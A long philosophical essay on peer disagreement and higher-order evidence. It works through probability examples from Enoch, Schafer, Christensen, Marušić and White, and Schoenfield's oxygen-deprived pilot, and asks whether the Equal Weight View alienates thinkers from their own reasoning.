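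Suppose 100 people have a reliability of 0.9 and another 100 have a reliability of 0.6. If they all answer one question, 90 of the better judges and 60 of the worse ones will be right. Better judges make up 90 of the 150 people who are right, or 60%, so if you learned that you were right, your expected reliability would rise to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. Only 10 of the 50 people who are wrong, or 20%, are better judges, so if you learned that your peer was wrong, your peer's expected reliability would fall to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66.

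If you learn only that the two of you disagree, you know that exactly one of you is wrong, and each of you is equally likely to be the one. Your estimate of each person's reliability is then 0.72, halfway between 0.78 and 0.66.

| What you learn or assume | Your expected reliability | Your peer's expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| You disagree | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| You disagree, and p is true | 0.78 | 0.66 |
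| You disagree, and p is false | 0.66 | 0.78 |

A disagreement is evidence that your peer is less reliable than you thought, as Enoch holds, but it is equally strong evidence that you are less reliable than you thought. You get a lower estimate for your peer than for yourself only if you also assume that p is true. Your peer, who assumes that p is false, gets the same two estimates but assigns the lower one to you.

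You might think p is probably true but not certain. Let c be your credence in p after learning of the disagreement. Your expected reliability is 0.66 + 0.12c, and your peer's is 0.78 − 0.12c. At c = 0.5, the two are equal. If you kept the credence of 0.75 that your own answer originally justified, your expected reliability would stay at 0.75 and your peer's would fall to 0.69.

How far you demote the other person thus depends on c, so you have to settle c first. If you then cited the demotion as your reason for staying confident in p, you would be using your confidence in p to support itself. Repeating this step over many disputes would raise you further and further above your peers, and Elga considers it absurd that anyone could establish their superiority just by noting disagreements.

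Demoting a peer is reasonable when something other than the disputed judgment favours your answer. If your friend says that each person owes $280 for a modest dinner and you say $28, you have good reason to favour $28 before anyone does the sum. If that reason justifies a credence of 0.9 in $28, then with the reliabilities in the illustration, you should put your own reliability at about 0.77 and your friend's at about 0.67. If you had been the one who said $280, you should have demoted yourself by the same amount.

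Enoch could answer that your credence in p comes from the mousse, or from the figures on the bill, rather than from an estimate of your reliability, and you still have that evidence after your friend disagrees. But it seems to each diner at the restaurant that they reasoned correctly from the bill. On the right-reasons view, only the diner who got $43 may demote the other, and neither can tell from the disagreement which of them reasoned correctly. If seeming to have reasoned correctly is enough, each may demote the other, and one of them will be making a mistake.

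### Two lists of answers

Karl Schafer uses similar reasoning to argue that epistemic peers are rarer than philosophers tend to assume. In Peter's account, Schafer starts from the idea that you are entitled to rely on your own faculties without first gathering evidence about them. If you have no special information about a stranger, your main evidence of their reliability is how often they agree with you. Agreement suggests that they are as reliable as you are, and disagreement suggests that they are less reliable. Since strangers will disagree with you about some things, you should normally give your own opinions somewhat more weight than theirs.

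Schafer supports this with a thought experiment. You have a list of 100 yes/no questions with answers, and you know that each answer is 95% likely to be correct. You then receive a new list that gives the same answers to the first 95 questions and different answers to the last five. You know nothing else about the new list. Schafer concludes that you should think it less reliable than the old one.

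Peter objects that the new list might be completely accurate. You should expect about five mistakes in the old list, and they could be the five answers on which the lists differ. The less reliable the old list is, the more seriously you have to take this possibility. If it were only 80% reliable, you would expect it to contain 20 mistakes, and it would be odd to assume that any difference was a mistake in the new list.

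Peter's objection is that Schafer has overlooked a possibility. A calculation shows that, if the two lists make their errors independently, the evidence actually favours that possibility. Let a be the reliability of the old list and b the reliability of the new one. On a yes/no question, the lists agree if both are right, which has probability ab, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b). They therefore agree at the rate

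ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the old list is 95% reliable (a = 0.95), you would expect a 90% reliable new list to agree with it on 86 questions out of 100. You would expect an equally good new list (b = 0.95) to agree on 90.5. On average, the new list would be right in half of the 9.5 disagreements and the old list in the other half. You would expect a perfect new list to agree on 95, which is the number you found.

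If errors are independent, 95 agreements are about four times as likely from a perfect list as from one that is 95% reliable, and about 74 times as likely as from one that is 90% reliable. If you initially regarded every reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, you should now expect the new list to be about 97.5% reliable, with roughly an 88% chance that it is better than the old list.

Schafer's conclusion would follow if the old list's answers were still 95% likely to be correct on the five questions where the lists differ. Suppose 95 of the old answers are correct, including x of the five disputed ones. The new list loses those x correct answers and gains the other 5 − x, so it has 95 − x + (5 − x) = 100 − 2x correct answers. If each disputed old answer is still 95% likely to be correct, the expected value of x is 4.75, and the new list has about 90.5 correct answers. If x is 2.5,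 the lists are equally good, and if x is 0, the new list is perfect. Before you saw the new list, 95% was the right probability for each old answer. Keeping it for the disputed answers is like keeping your credence in p at 0.75 after your peer has concluded not-p.

The result is different if the lists share errors. Suppose someone made the new list by copying the old one and accidentally changed five answers. The 95 matches would be no evidence of whether the answers were correct, and most of the five changes would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Schafer would be correct about this list. In an intermediate case, two lists that are each 95% reliable share half their mistakes, and they will agree on about 95 questions. So you can't tell from 95 agreements which list is better without some idea of how far the errors overlap.

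People often share errors because they had the same teachers or read the same books. This makes agreement a poorer measure of someone's reliability, but it doesn't show that the people who disagree with you are wrong. If a friend learned everything they know about wine from you, they may agree with you constantly without being a good judge of it. A stranger who trained elsewhere may disagree with you more often and be a better judge.

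You can sometimes detect shared errors from the rate of agreement. If the errors were independent, an old list that was 80% reliable would match even a perfect list on only 80 of 100 questions, on average. Finding 95 matches would be strong evidence that the lists had a common source.

Prior information about the new list can also reverse the result. If only one in every 1,000 new lists is perfect and the rest are 90% reliable, the 95 agreements still favour a perfect list by about 74 to 1, but they raise its probability only from 0.1% to about 7%. The new list is therefore still probably worse than the old one. This conclusion depends on what you already knew about lists of that kind, which would have led you to rate the new list below the old one before comparing any answers.

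Schafer acknowledges that his argument depends on such a starting point. In a passage that Peter quotes, he asks whether the basic confidence we may have in other people is as high as that we may have in ourselves, and accepts that if it is, his argument "collapses". In the thought experiment, you also know that the old list is 95% reliable, but self-trust doesn't give you such knowledge about your own faculties. If Peter is right that self-trust only permits you to rely on your faculties, you are like someone who has to use the old list without knowing how good it is, and who can't treat a mismatch as evidence against the new one.

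### Knowing more about yourself than about the other person

A disagreement can lower your estimate of the other person's reliability far more than your estimate of your own, even if you don't treat p as settled. This can happen when you have good independent evidence about your own reliability and much less about theirs. In Christensen's example, 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, and the other 1%, from a publisher called Acme that does no research, are only 1% accurate. You bought yours from a very reliable publisher, so you are sure it is one of the accurate ones. A stranger has an almanac you know nothing about. Its expected accuracy is just over 97%, so as far as you know it is almost as good as yours.

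When you look up one claim and the stranger's almanac contradicts yours, Christensen observes, your confidence in the claim should fall sharply. If each claim is either true or false and the almanacs make their errors independently, it should fall from 98% to about 60%. The chance that the stranger has an Acme rises from 1% to about 20%, and the expected accuracy of the stranger's almanac falls from 97% to about 79%. Your estimate of your own almanac's general accuracy doesn't change, because you were already sure of it.

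In a variant that Christensen mentions in a footnote, your almanac is slightly less accurate than the good ones, so that after the disagreement the two almanacs are equally likely to be right about the claim. On the same figures, the expected accuracy of the stranger's almanac still falls sharply, to about 82%. This is because an error in yours would be a rare mistake by a good almanac, whereas if the stranger's is wrong, there is about one chance in three that it is an Acme. So you can have good reason to lower your opinion of someone's general reliability while being completely undecided about who is right this time.

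Further disagreements can be strong evidence that the other source is less reliable. In Christensen's example, the almanacs disagree on 17 claims in a row, but the figures imply that three disagreements are enough for you to regain your confidence in the original claim. The chance that the stranger has an Acme is about 86% after two disagreements and above 99% after three. Christensen uses the example to explain a case from Kelly, in which another student at a meteorology seminar disagrees with you about one independent claim after another. You needn't become agnostic about all of them. Two competent meteorologists would almost never disagree so often, so one of you is probably very bad at meteorology. If you had good reason beforehand to be especially sure that it wasn't you, you can conclude that it is probably the other student.

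In this reasoning, you rely on the number of disagreements and on what you knew about yourself before the first one, so you don't use the disputed claims as premises. Christensen stresses that the rarity of bad almanacs wouldn't give you this advantage, because they are just as rare for the stranger. If you had picked your own almanac at random, 17 disagreements would show that one of you almost certainly had an Acme, but it would be just as likely to be you as the stranger.

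## Is something lost when a person treats their own convictions as data?

When you disagree with a friend, one of the two sources is your own thinking, and you have already reached a conclusion, whereas you can compare your almanac with a stranger's without having any view about the claims in them. Marušić and White argue that the Equal Weight View alienates you from that conclusion. To give your answer of $43 and your friend's answer of $45 equal weight, you have to stop reasoning from the figures on the bill and start reasoning from the fact that you believe the share is $43. They object to this change in how you reason, and don't claim that $43 is more likely to be right because it is your answer.

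### Making up your mind and reporting on it

This objection rests on a contrast that the philosopher Richard Moran drew in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), a book about how knowing your own mind differs from knowing someone else's. His *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004) describes two kinds of question that people ask about themselves. If you stop in a doorway and ask yourself what you were about to do, you are asking a theoretical question, which you answer by discovering an intention you already had. If you ask yourself what you think about your chances of arriving on time, you are asking a deliberative question, which you answer by thinking about the traffic and coming to a conclusion.

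People usually treat questions about their own beliefs as deliberative. Moran's *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004) gives the example of being asked whether you believe that your neighbours own a dog. You answer by thinking about the neighbours, not by examining your own behaviour for signs of the belief. Moran calls this transparency, meaning that you answer whether you believe something in the same way as you answer whether it is true. This works because your conclusion about the neighbours is your belief about them. If something else determined what you believed, you would have to observe yourself to find out.

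Moran calls a statement of belief that you reach in this way an avowal. If you avow that the neighbours own a dog, other people can ask for your reasons and hold you responsible if there is no dog. Someone who saw you buy dog biscuits for next door could also conclude that you believe it, but they would be committed only to a claim about you. You can take the same outside view of yourself, for example by working out from your behaviour that you believe a colleague dislikes you, while seeing no reason to think they do. Moran describes this kind of self-knowledge as alienated.

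### Reasoning from the fact that you believe something

At the restaurant, you can use your own judgment in two ways. You can reason, "Half of $85.20 is $42.60, so the share is $43." Or you can reason, "I think it's $43, my friend thinks it's $45, and we are right equally often, so the two answers are about equally likely." In the second, your conviction appears only as a fact about you. Marušić and White point out that you haven't changed your mind about the arithmetic. If you had found a mistake, you would have dropped $43, and it wouldn't matter that you used to believe it. But it still seems to you that the bill shows the share is $43, even though you treat the share as an open question.

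A conciliationist might reply that you can use as evidence only the fact that you thought the share was $43 before you heard your friend's answer, and not your present conviction. Marušić and White see no reason to give weight to what you used to think unless you are still somewhat inclined to think it. They add that if you heard your friend's answer before you looked at the bill, then did the sum and got $43, you would have no earlier opinion to use. You would have to notice that you were inclined to believe $43, and decline to endorse it.

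The Loop Case counts against the first part of this answer. After your cigarette, you are no longer inclined to think that turning the trolley is permissible, but your earlier reaction still seems to be a reason for doubt. Past opinions can count in arithmetic too. If you lose the bill but find a note in your handwriting that gives the share as $43, the note is good evidence even though you have no present view of the figures. An old answer loses its weight when you discover what was wrong with it, not when you merely stop feeling convinced.

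Doing a sum without believing the result isn't obviously harmful. A student who gets 43, and knows that the textbook gives 45, will normally look for a slip before believing 43. This doesn't estrange the student from arithmetic, because they still follow each step and will believe 43 if they find that the book has a misprint. The textbook is more reliable than the student, whereas your friend is only as reliable as you are. That difference affects how much you should doubt your answer, but not whether doubting it in this way alienates you from it.

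### Learning that you are one of the experts

Conciliationists can also argue that the outside view is the right one. Earl Conee, in *Peerage* (2009), argues that in long-standing scholarly disputes no side has an overall balance of undefeated reasons in its favour. In a thought experiment from that paper, which Marušić and White discuss, you learn that experts have long disagreed about a proposition, X, but not what X is. The two sides are equally able and well informed, and they know each other's reasons. On this information, you have no better reason to think that X is true than that it is false. Conee thinks this would still be so if you then learned that you are one of the experts who accept X.

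Marušić and White reply that the result depends on how you find out. You might learn that X is the claim that free will is compatible with determinism. As an expert on the question, you would recognise X as your own view and remember your reasons for it. You would then naturally think you had better reason to accept X than to reject it, but you would be relying on the arguments for X, not on the fact that you believe it.

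Alternatively, someone might tell you that you accept X without telling you what X is. Marušić and White agree that this news gives you no reason to accept X, but they doubt that we can learn much from this version about ordinary disagreements, in which people know what they are arguing about. Here you don't have access to the reasons behind your belief, so you can think of it only as a fact about an expert who happens to be you. The thought experiment was meant to justify the Equal Weight View's requirement that you think of your belief that way even when you do have the reasons.

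This diagnosis weakens the thought experiment as an argument for the Equal Weight View, but it doesn't show that you should favour X once you know what it is. Conee concludes that the special force of the details could not justify one side. You already knew that some experts found the case for X convincing and that equally able experts did not. When you learn what X is, you find the case convincing again, as you could have predicted. You would be entitled to favour X only if the arguments for it were better, not just if they seemed better to you, and the experts disagree about whether they are.

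### Disagreement in shared inquiry

The published paper grew out of a failed argument, which Marušić recalls in a postscript. In a 2016 talk at Northwestern University, he argued that a belief involves commitment, as a promise does, so treating your belief as a psychological fact is a failure of responsibility. The philosopher Baron Reed objected that you should let go of a belief if you have reason to think it is mistaken, whereas you should keep a promise when you are tempted to break it. Marušić found this objection devastating. White, who was in the audience, suggested that the real problem with treating beliefs as psychological facts is that it prevents people from reasoning together.

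In Marušić and White's main example, you and I are trying to work out who stole some jewels. We have the same clues, but you think it was the butler and I think it was the nephew. If I treat your belief as evidence against the butler, I am treating you as one more clue, like the footprints in the garden. Your own reasons for suspecting him are the footprints and whatever else you think points to him. Marušić and White hold that people who reason together want to reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, so that they can say what they believe and why. Your belief can't be one of those shared reasons, because it isn't one of your reasons for suspecting the butler.

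Marušić and White make the same objection to Kelly's Total Evidence View, on which the original evidence and a peer's opinion both count. In one of Kelly's cases, you prove a famous mathematical conjecture, and one colleague after another tells you the proof is unsound. Kelly thinks you should lose confidence. They point out that none of these colleagues gives a reason. Mathematicians who reject a proof normally identify the step they think is wrong, and then you can discuss it.

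On Marušić and White's own view, a disagreement during a shared inquiry is a reason to go back over the evidence together. While we are still working on the theft, I should base my confidence on the clues and not on your opinion of them, but I may not ignore you either. Each of us has to answer the other's questions, be willing to change our mind, and keep the matter open while the other has unanswered objections. Marušić and White call this requirement broadly ethical, since it comes from what we owe each other as partners.

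A disagreement may be a reason to suspend judgment without being evidence. Marušić and White illustrate this with an example from Mark Schroeder, in which a doctor sends a growth on your skin for testing. All your previous growths were benign, and this one probably is too. It still makes sense to wait for the result before concluding that it is. The fact that the result will arrive soon isn't evidence about the growth, but it is a reason not to make up your mind yet.

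This account conflicts with Independence because it lets you use your original reasoning to explain why you think your friend is wrong. The explanation need not beg the question. If you show your friend that half of $85.20 is $42.60, they can check it. But if you say only that the answer is $43 and that they must therefore be unreliable, they have no reason to change their mind.

### Is the other person's answer evidence?

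On an episode of the podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, Marušić discussed the paper with the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard. Hanson objected that another person's opinion is relevant evidence. He compared shared inquiry to a criminal trial. A detective may have impressions of a suspect that a court won't admit, and may have to keep working to find evidence that it will admit. That rule can be good, but the detective's impressions are still evidence. Hanson accepted that some conversations go better when people discuss only the arguments, but this doesn't settle what they should believe given everything they know.

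Marušić replied that he wasn't proposing a rule about what people may say. He compared reasoning with someone to taking them at their word. If you accept an unfaithful lover's promise not to cheat again, he argued, you are trusting them, and you can't at the same time be predicting their behaviour from their record. Hanson answered that people in this situation often do mention the record, and Marušić agreed that they may. Callard offered a simpler explanation of why arguments come first, which is that learning that somebody believes a claim doesn't help you understand why it's true.

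Callard's explanation fits many discussions, but it is compatible with Hanson's point that a belief can be evidence without explaining anything. You can reasonably trust a clock even though its hands don't explain why it is four in the afternoon. At the end of the conversation, Marušić conceded that he was not answering the question as philosophers usually ask it. He would prefer them to ask what it is to reason with another person.

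An example in *Conciliation without Command* (Chaturvedi and Kashyap, 2026) makes it hard to deny that a peer's answer is evidence. You and an equally reliable peer solve a mathematics problem with four possible answers: 23, 25, 28 and 29. You get 28 and your peer gets 25. You should now be less confident in 28 and consider 25 more likely than 23 or 29. If the disagreement were only a reason to reopen the question, it would give you no reason to favor 25 over 23 or 29.

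Suppose each of you is right 70% of the time, your wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, and your errors are independent. If all the answers were equally likely beforehand, your result of 28 should give you a credence of 0.7 in that answer and 0.1 in each of the others.

| What you know | 23 | 25 | 28 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You got 28 | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Your peer got something else | 19% | 19% | 44% | 19% |
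| Your peer got 25 | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% |

Once you know that your peer got 25, your credence in 23 falls below its starting value, because neither of you chose it.

The argument about shared reasons also seems weaker when applied to both opinions together. A diner's belief that the share is $43 isn't a reason for that diner to believe it. But both diners can accept that they disagree, that each has been right in half of their past disagreements, and that they should therefore be undecided until they check. They then share both the conclusion and the reasons for it, even though the reasons are about themselves.

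### When the conversation has to stop

Marušić and White argue that the norms of shared inquiry often apply even to people who disagree but never meet. They think that if you work hard on the arguments in a paper by the philosopher David Lewis and still disagree, it would be unreasonable to adopt his conclusion because he was a first-rate philosopher. Lewis offered his arguments, not his belief, as reasons to accept the conclusion. On their view, you should ask how he might have answered your criticisms. They compare deferring to Lewis with telling a speaker after a talk, "If you say so, then it is quite likely to be true," which is flattering but isn't a philosophical response.

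This is good advice for reading Lewis, because philosophers mostly want to understand the arguments. It is worse advice for someone who only needs the right answer. If you work out your restaurant bill as $43, and a stranger who you know is as good at arithmetic as you are leaves a note saying $45 and goes home, you can't discuss it with them, but the note should still make you doubt your answer.

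Chaturvedi and Kashyap use absent peers of this kind to argue against a different account. In 2013, Fabienne Peter argued that people who deliberate together are accountable to one another, and that this gives you a reason to shift towards a peer's opinion. The reason resembles the one you have when someone says "Get off my foot!" You should move because they have the authority to demand it, and not only because you are hurting them. Chaturvedi and Kashyap reply that someone who is dead, or who never knew you were working on the question, cannot demand anything of you, but their disagreement can still be a reason to revise your belief.

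In Chaturvedi and Kashyap's own explanation, the peer's answer is evidence about both the question and your reliability, and rationality requires you to take such evidence into account without begging the question. You would have to do the same if the evidence came from a thermometer or a blood test, so this isn't something you owe to your peer. They allow that people in a shared practice such as science may have further duties to each other, including a duty to answer objections. They add that Peter's later work on self-trust agrees with their explanation.

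This argument does not apply to Marušić and White, who, unlike Peter, deny that accountability gives you a reason to move towards a peer's opinion while you are reasoning together. But the absent stranger is a problem for them too, unless they accept that people outside any shared inquiry may use each other's beliefs as evidence. They accept this for relationships that have broken down. They say that if your colleagues really did reject your proof without explanation, it might be appropriate to treat the rejections as evidence, because your colleagues would already have stopped treating you as someone to reason with.

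A deadline creates a harder problem, because two people may be reasoning well together and still run out of time. When Hanson raised this, Marušić first answered that they should talk more. Hanson pointed out that people constantly have to make decisions, and that life "demands that you have opinions on things at inconvenient times." Callard doubted that there is always a correct opinion to have at such times. She suggested that how seriously you should take a disagreement may depend on your responsibilities and on how many lives are at stake.

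Advice to suspend judgment doesn't specify a probability. Marušić said in the same conversation that suspending judgment is compatible with having a very high credence, and the medical example illustrates this. While you wait for the laboratory result, you can be 95% confident that the growth is benign, and the wait is no reason to lower that figure. If your friend's answer were like the laboratory result, you could keep a credence of 0.9 in $43 while remaining willing to discuss it.

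The diners' record shows what is wrong with staying 90% confident in your own answer when your friend disagrees. At that confidence, staking $9 to win $1 is a fair bet. Suppose you made this bet in 100 disagreements and were right in half of them. You would win $50 and lose $450. If you have to say how confident you are before you can check the sum, your friend's answer and record should affect what you say. You can still go over the bill together afterwards.

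### Impaired pilots and biased forecasters

Marušić and White accept some outside views of your own thinking. If you learn you may have taken a drug that impairs your reasoning without your noticing, they agree that you will rightly feel some alienation from that reasoning. Schoenfield's pilot, who may be short of oxygen, is in the same position and would be foolish to dismiss the warning because the fuel calculation looks correct. But Marušić and White see a big difference between having made a mistake and being unable to think clearly. If you might have made a mistake, you can look for it by going back over your reasoning.

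Chaturvedi and Kashyap describe two cases that make the difference look smaller. Gargi, an expert logician, is 90% confident that a conclusion follows from some premises. In one case, an equally good logician, Maitreyi, is only 10% confident. In the other, Gargi learns that she has taken a drug that makes her right only half the time, however sure she feels. If nothing else favours either answer, she should end up at 50% in both cases. *More hope for conciliationism* argues more generally that if higher-order evidence of any kind should affect what we believe, conciliationism probably follows.

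The cases still differ in what Gargi should do next. If she has taken the drug, she would be checking her proof with the same impaired reasoning, so she should wait until it wears off or ask someone else. If Maitreyi disagrees with her, the two of them can go through the proof line by line. Marušić and White are right that this is usually the best response to a disagreement, but it doesn't give Gargi a reason to be more than 50% confident before they start.

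Moran also thinks an outside view of yourself can be appropriate, or even necessary. If you are taking part in an experiment and someone explains that what you seem to see will be unreal, you may decline to believe your eyes. Moran regards this as ordinary adjustment of belief to the total evidence. Someone with a phobia knows that their fear doesn't respond to their judgment about what is dangerous, but they can still take responsibility for it by finding ways to manage it.

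A forecaster who corrects a known bias does something similar. Suppose you find that events you considered 80% likely in past forecasts happened only 65% of the time. You now study a strike, conclude that there is an 80% chance it will end by Friday, and publish 65%. You have treated your conclusion as a reading from a gauge that runs high. But you had to think about the strike to reach that conclusion, and you can explain both your reasons and the correction. You also accept your record as a reason for the correction, so a colleague can use it without treating you as a mere object.

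Hanson gave another example of using your own conclusions as evidence. If you have thought through a problem in your marriage a dozen times and reached the same tentative conclusion each time, it can be reasonable to stop and act on it. The repetition is some evidence that you didn't slip. If you add up a bill three times and get $43 each time, a careless mistake is less likely than it was after the first attempt. But if you misread the total at the start and used that figure each time, you would repeat the error. You may likewise repeat the same misunderstanding each time you think about your marriage.

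Treating your convictions as data can also change them. In Moran's example, a man who is ashamed of his conduct reflects that his shame shows he is rather a good chap, and concludes that he has less to be ashamed of. But his shame was evidence of good character only while it was his settled view of what he had done, and he unsettles that view by using his shame to reconsider how ashamed he should be. An observer could draw the same conclusion about him without affecting his shame.

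Something similar can happen to the forecaster. If you know you will cut your 80% to 65%, you may start writing 90% for a strike you would once have put at 80%. You can then no longer use your old record to correct the new figure, because you made the earlier estimates without allowing for a correction. To keep using your judgment as an instrument, you have to form an honest opinion about the strike before you ask how reliable that opinion is.

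## Can a coherent thinker update on their own reasoning as on a gauge?

The forecaster thinks about the strike, concludes 80%, and then publishes 65% to correct for past mistakes. Marušić and White worry that people who treat their conclusions this way become alienated from them. A separate worry from probability theory is that a perfectly coherent thinker may have no consistent way to make this correction.

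A coherent thinker, in the Bayesian sense, has credences that obey the laws of probability and updates them by conditionalization. When you learn something, conditionalization requires you to adopt the credences you already had on the supposition that it was true. If you thought a strike was 70% likely supposing the talks failed, and all you learn is that they failed, your credence in a strike should become 70%. The gauge formula applies this rule.

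### The pilot and the dials

In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield uses a new version of the pilot example. A cargo pilot is flying from London to Philadelphia when the employer says it would be better to deliver the goods to Los Angeles, without stopping to refuel. At first the pilot gives even odds to having enough fuel. The pilot then reads the dials, knowing that they strongly support one answer but not yet knowing which. After reasoning correctly from the readings, the pilot becomes confident that there is enough.

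Ground control now reports that the pilot has been short of oxygen for several minutes. Pilots in this condition feel normal but do no better than chance at this kind of reasoning. The report is false, but the pilot has strong reason to trust it. Many philosophers think the pilot's credence should go back to about 0.5.

In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield imagines a "cocky pilot" who accepts the statistics but replies, in effect, "I've done the reasoning, and there is enough fuel. So this must be one of the times I got it right." The Independence principle is meant to block this reply. But a coherent thinker has a reason to ignore the warning that doesn't sound cocky.

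Suppose that the dial readings, correctly interpreted, make it 90% likely that there is enough fuel. Before boarding, a coherent pilot's credence that there would be enough fuel, conditional on those readings, would have been 0.9. It would still have been 0.9 conditional on the pilot also being short of oxygen at the time, because the pilot's brain doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. Conditionalization therefore requires the pilot to stay at 0.9 after hearing from ground control, and a pilot who drops to 0.5 violates it.

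The rule also seems to give the pilot more accurate opinions. A common way to score a credence is to square its difference from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. In 100 flights with these readings, 90 would have enough fuel. A credence of 0.9 on every flight would score 0.09 on average, and a credence of 0.5 would score 0.25. So before take-off, the pilot should expect to be more accurate by responding to the dials alone than by responding to both the dials and the warning. This is odd, because people normally expect to do better with more evidence.

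However, the comparison assumes that the pilot will interpret the dials correctly. A pilot who does no better than chance will have a credence of 0.9 that there is enough fuel on half of these flights and 0.1 on the other half, for an average score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from a constant credence of 0.5. Schoenfield has elsewhere distinguished the best procedure to follow from the best procedure to plan to follow, and these figures show how the two can differ. Trusting the dials is the better policy for someone who can do it correctly, but a pilot who may be short of oxygen has good reason to plan on a credence of 0.5.

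### Can Bayesians make an exception?

One response is to accept that conditionalization doesn't apply to higher-order evidence. Bayesians already make exceptions for people who forget things or who haven't worked out all the logical consequences of their beliefs. But Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that an exception for higher-order evidence would cover nearly all evidence.

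In their example, you know there are wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office, but you aren't sure how strongly this supports the claim that he carves wood there, since he might have brought them in on his boots. If you learned that the shavings were strong evidence of carving, you would become more confident that he carves. This relation is symmetrical in probability theory, so learning that he does carve should make you more confident that the shavings were strong evidence. Suppose you think it equally likely that the shavings make carving 90% probable and that they make it only 50% probable. Learning that Roger carves should raise your credence in the 90% figure from 0.5 to about 0.64.

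Hedden and Dorst conclude that if the standard rules failed for all higher-order evidence, they would almost never hold. In a conference talk, Elmitt (2026) replied that the problem comes from conflating two kinds of higher-order evidence. Elmitt argues that you can accept Hedden and Dorst's observation about ordinary evidence without accepting that the standard rules fail everywhere.

Some such distinction seems right, because conditionalization directly gives the 0.64 in Roger's case. The pilot's case is hard because the warning concerns the thinking the pilot used to interpret the dials, and a coherent pilot's credences about the dials were already set before any of that thinking.

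### Why faulty eyesight is easier

Conditionalization also works well when you learn that your eyes are unreliable. In Schoenfield's example, you have a credence of 0.5 that the wall in the next room is red. You go in, it looks red, and you become confident that it is. Someone then tells you that your colour vision is faulty and that you have only an even chance of judging such a wall correctly, so you return to 0.5.

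This breaks no rule. Before you went in, you would already have said that the wall was probably red if it looked red to you, but that its looking red would be no evidence of its colour if your colour vision were no better than chance. In the gauge formula, r is 0.5, so you go back to your prior.

Your eyes matter in this example because you used them to form your opinion. If you had already been confident because you had ordered the red paint yourself, the news about your colour vision would have made little difference. Similarly, on the standard picture, a coherent pilot's view of what the dials support was never based on reasoning done in the air, so a fault in that reasoning can't undermine it.

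Some philosophers object even to treating perception as an instrument. If they are right, Bayesians also have trouble accounting for faulty eyesight. Schoenfield's contrast would still hold, because an unreliable friend's testimony would work equally well as an example.

### Judgments as readings

An obvious remedy is to suppose that the pilot is unsure what the dials support before reasoning about them. The pilot would then treat the judgment that the dials support the conclusion "there is enough fuel" as a reading from an instrument that measures what evidence supports. Schoenfield works through this proposal in detail.

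The pilot starts with a credence of 0.5 that the dials support "enough fuel". After thinking about the dials, the pilot notices their own judgment that the dials do support it, and becomes more confident that they do. Ground control then reports that such judgments are no better than chance, so the pilot returns to 0.5. The red wall case followed the same pattern.

The pilot also needs a way to get from the support claim to an opinion about fuel. Philosophers have proposed several "bridge principles" for this. Roughly, your credence should be an average of the credences that might be rational, weighted by how likely you think each is to be rational. Suppose the rational credence that there is enough fuel is 0.9 if the support claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The pilot's credences then change as follows.

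| Stage | Credence in the support claim | Credence in enough fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning about the dials | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After judging that they support "enough" | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| After hearing from ground control | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The method also seems to work from other starting points. If the pilot's confidence of having enough fuel was 0.8 before looking at the dials, the warning should bring it back to 0.8. On these figures, that requires a credence of 0.875 in the support claim. That credence is reasonable, because if there is probably enough fuel, the dials will probably show it.

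Some philosophers object to the proposal because an ideally rational Bayesian is supposed to have done all their reasoning before any evidence arrives, and so wouldn't need to test themselves to find out what the dials support. Schoenfield thinks this objection is fair, but says it creates a problem for anyone who also thinks the pilot should heed the warning. If the pilot's views about the dials don't depend on reasoning done during the flight, it is unclear why a fault in that reasoning should matter, or why the pilot should lower their confidence to 0.5 rather than to some other figure.

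Another objection is that the proposal starts a regress, because you would need a second instrument to work out what the first one's reading supports. Schoenfield answers that you need to treat only some of your reasoning as a reading. You can treat a complicated fuel calculation that way and still draw simple inferences directly.

### The trap

The table contradicts the example's initial assumption that the dials strongly support one answer. In the table's first row, the pilot has seen the dials but not yet reasoned about them, and the rational credence that there is enough fuel is 0.5. So the dials by themselves support neither "enough fuel" nor "not enough".

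A defender of the proposal could give up that assumption. Perhaps the dials alone support nothing, and they support "enough fuel" only together with the pilot's judgment about them. The pilot would still become confident after reasoning and return to 0.5 after the warning, which was the point of the proposal.

The pilot was supposed to judge that the dials support "enough fuel", and then treat that judgment as an instrument reading. But a pilot who has followed the argument this far believes that the dials alone support neither answer. Their credence that the dials support "enough" should therefore be near 0, not 0.5, and they can't sincerely judge something to be true that they believe is false.

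According to Schoenfield, the problem arises because rationality is both what the instrument is meant to detect and the source of the rules for using it. The pilot's judgment is about which credence the dials make rational, and one of the rules is to stay at 0.5 until you have a reading. Thermometers don't raise this problem. Even if you are required to have no opinion about the temperature until you read the thermometer, that requirement doesn't change the temperature.

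The trap would disappear if the pilot's instrument detected something other than rationality. Schoenfield uses an invented word to make this point, saying there would be no problem if people used their instruments to assess which attitudes were "shmational".

Arithmetic may provide a less artificial case. At the restaurant, you judge that half of $85.20 rounds up to $43, which is a claim about numbers, not about what you ought to believe. Before doing the calculation, you can be unsure of the answer. Afterwards, you can treat the fact that you got $43 as a reading from an instrument with a known record. You only have to say that someone who hasn't done the calculation isn't yet in a position to be confident of an answer, not that the bill supports no answer. This means giving up one part of the Bayesian ideal, since an ideal thinker is never unsure of a calculation.

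Other judgments are harder to separate from claims about rationality. For example, when you judge how strongly the shavings suggest that Roger carves wood, your instrument may simply be measuring how confident you ought to be, because there is no sum whose answer you could be estimating instead.

### Two kinds of credence in one pilot

Schoenfield proposes keeping the idea of reading an instrument but dropping the idea that the pilot is unsure what rationality requires. The proposal starts from an ambiguity in asking what someone believes. A person who has to say immediately whether 17 × 24 is more than 400 may have no idea, but given a minute, they will be sure that it is. You could describe them as undecided or as having the answer available.

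Schoenfield distinguishes your instantaneous credence, the opinion you would give at once, from your reflective credence, the one you would reach after careful thought. Before the flight, the pilot's instantaneous credence that the plane has enough fuel, supposing the dials give certain readings, is 0.5. The pilot's reflective credence is high, because they would work out the right answer if they thought about it.

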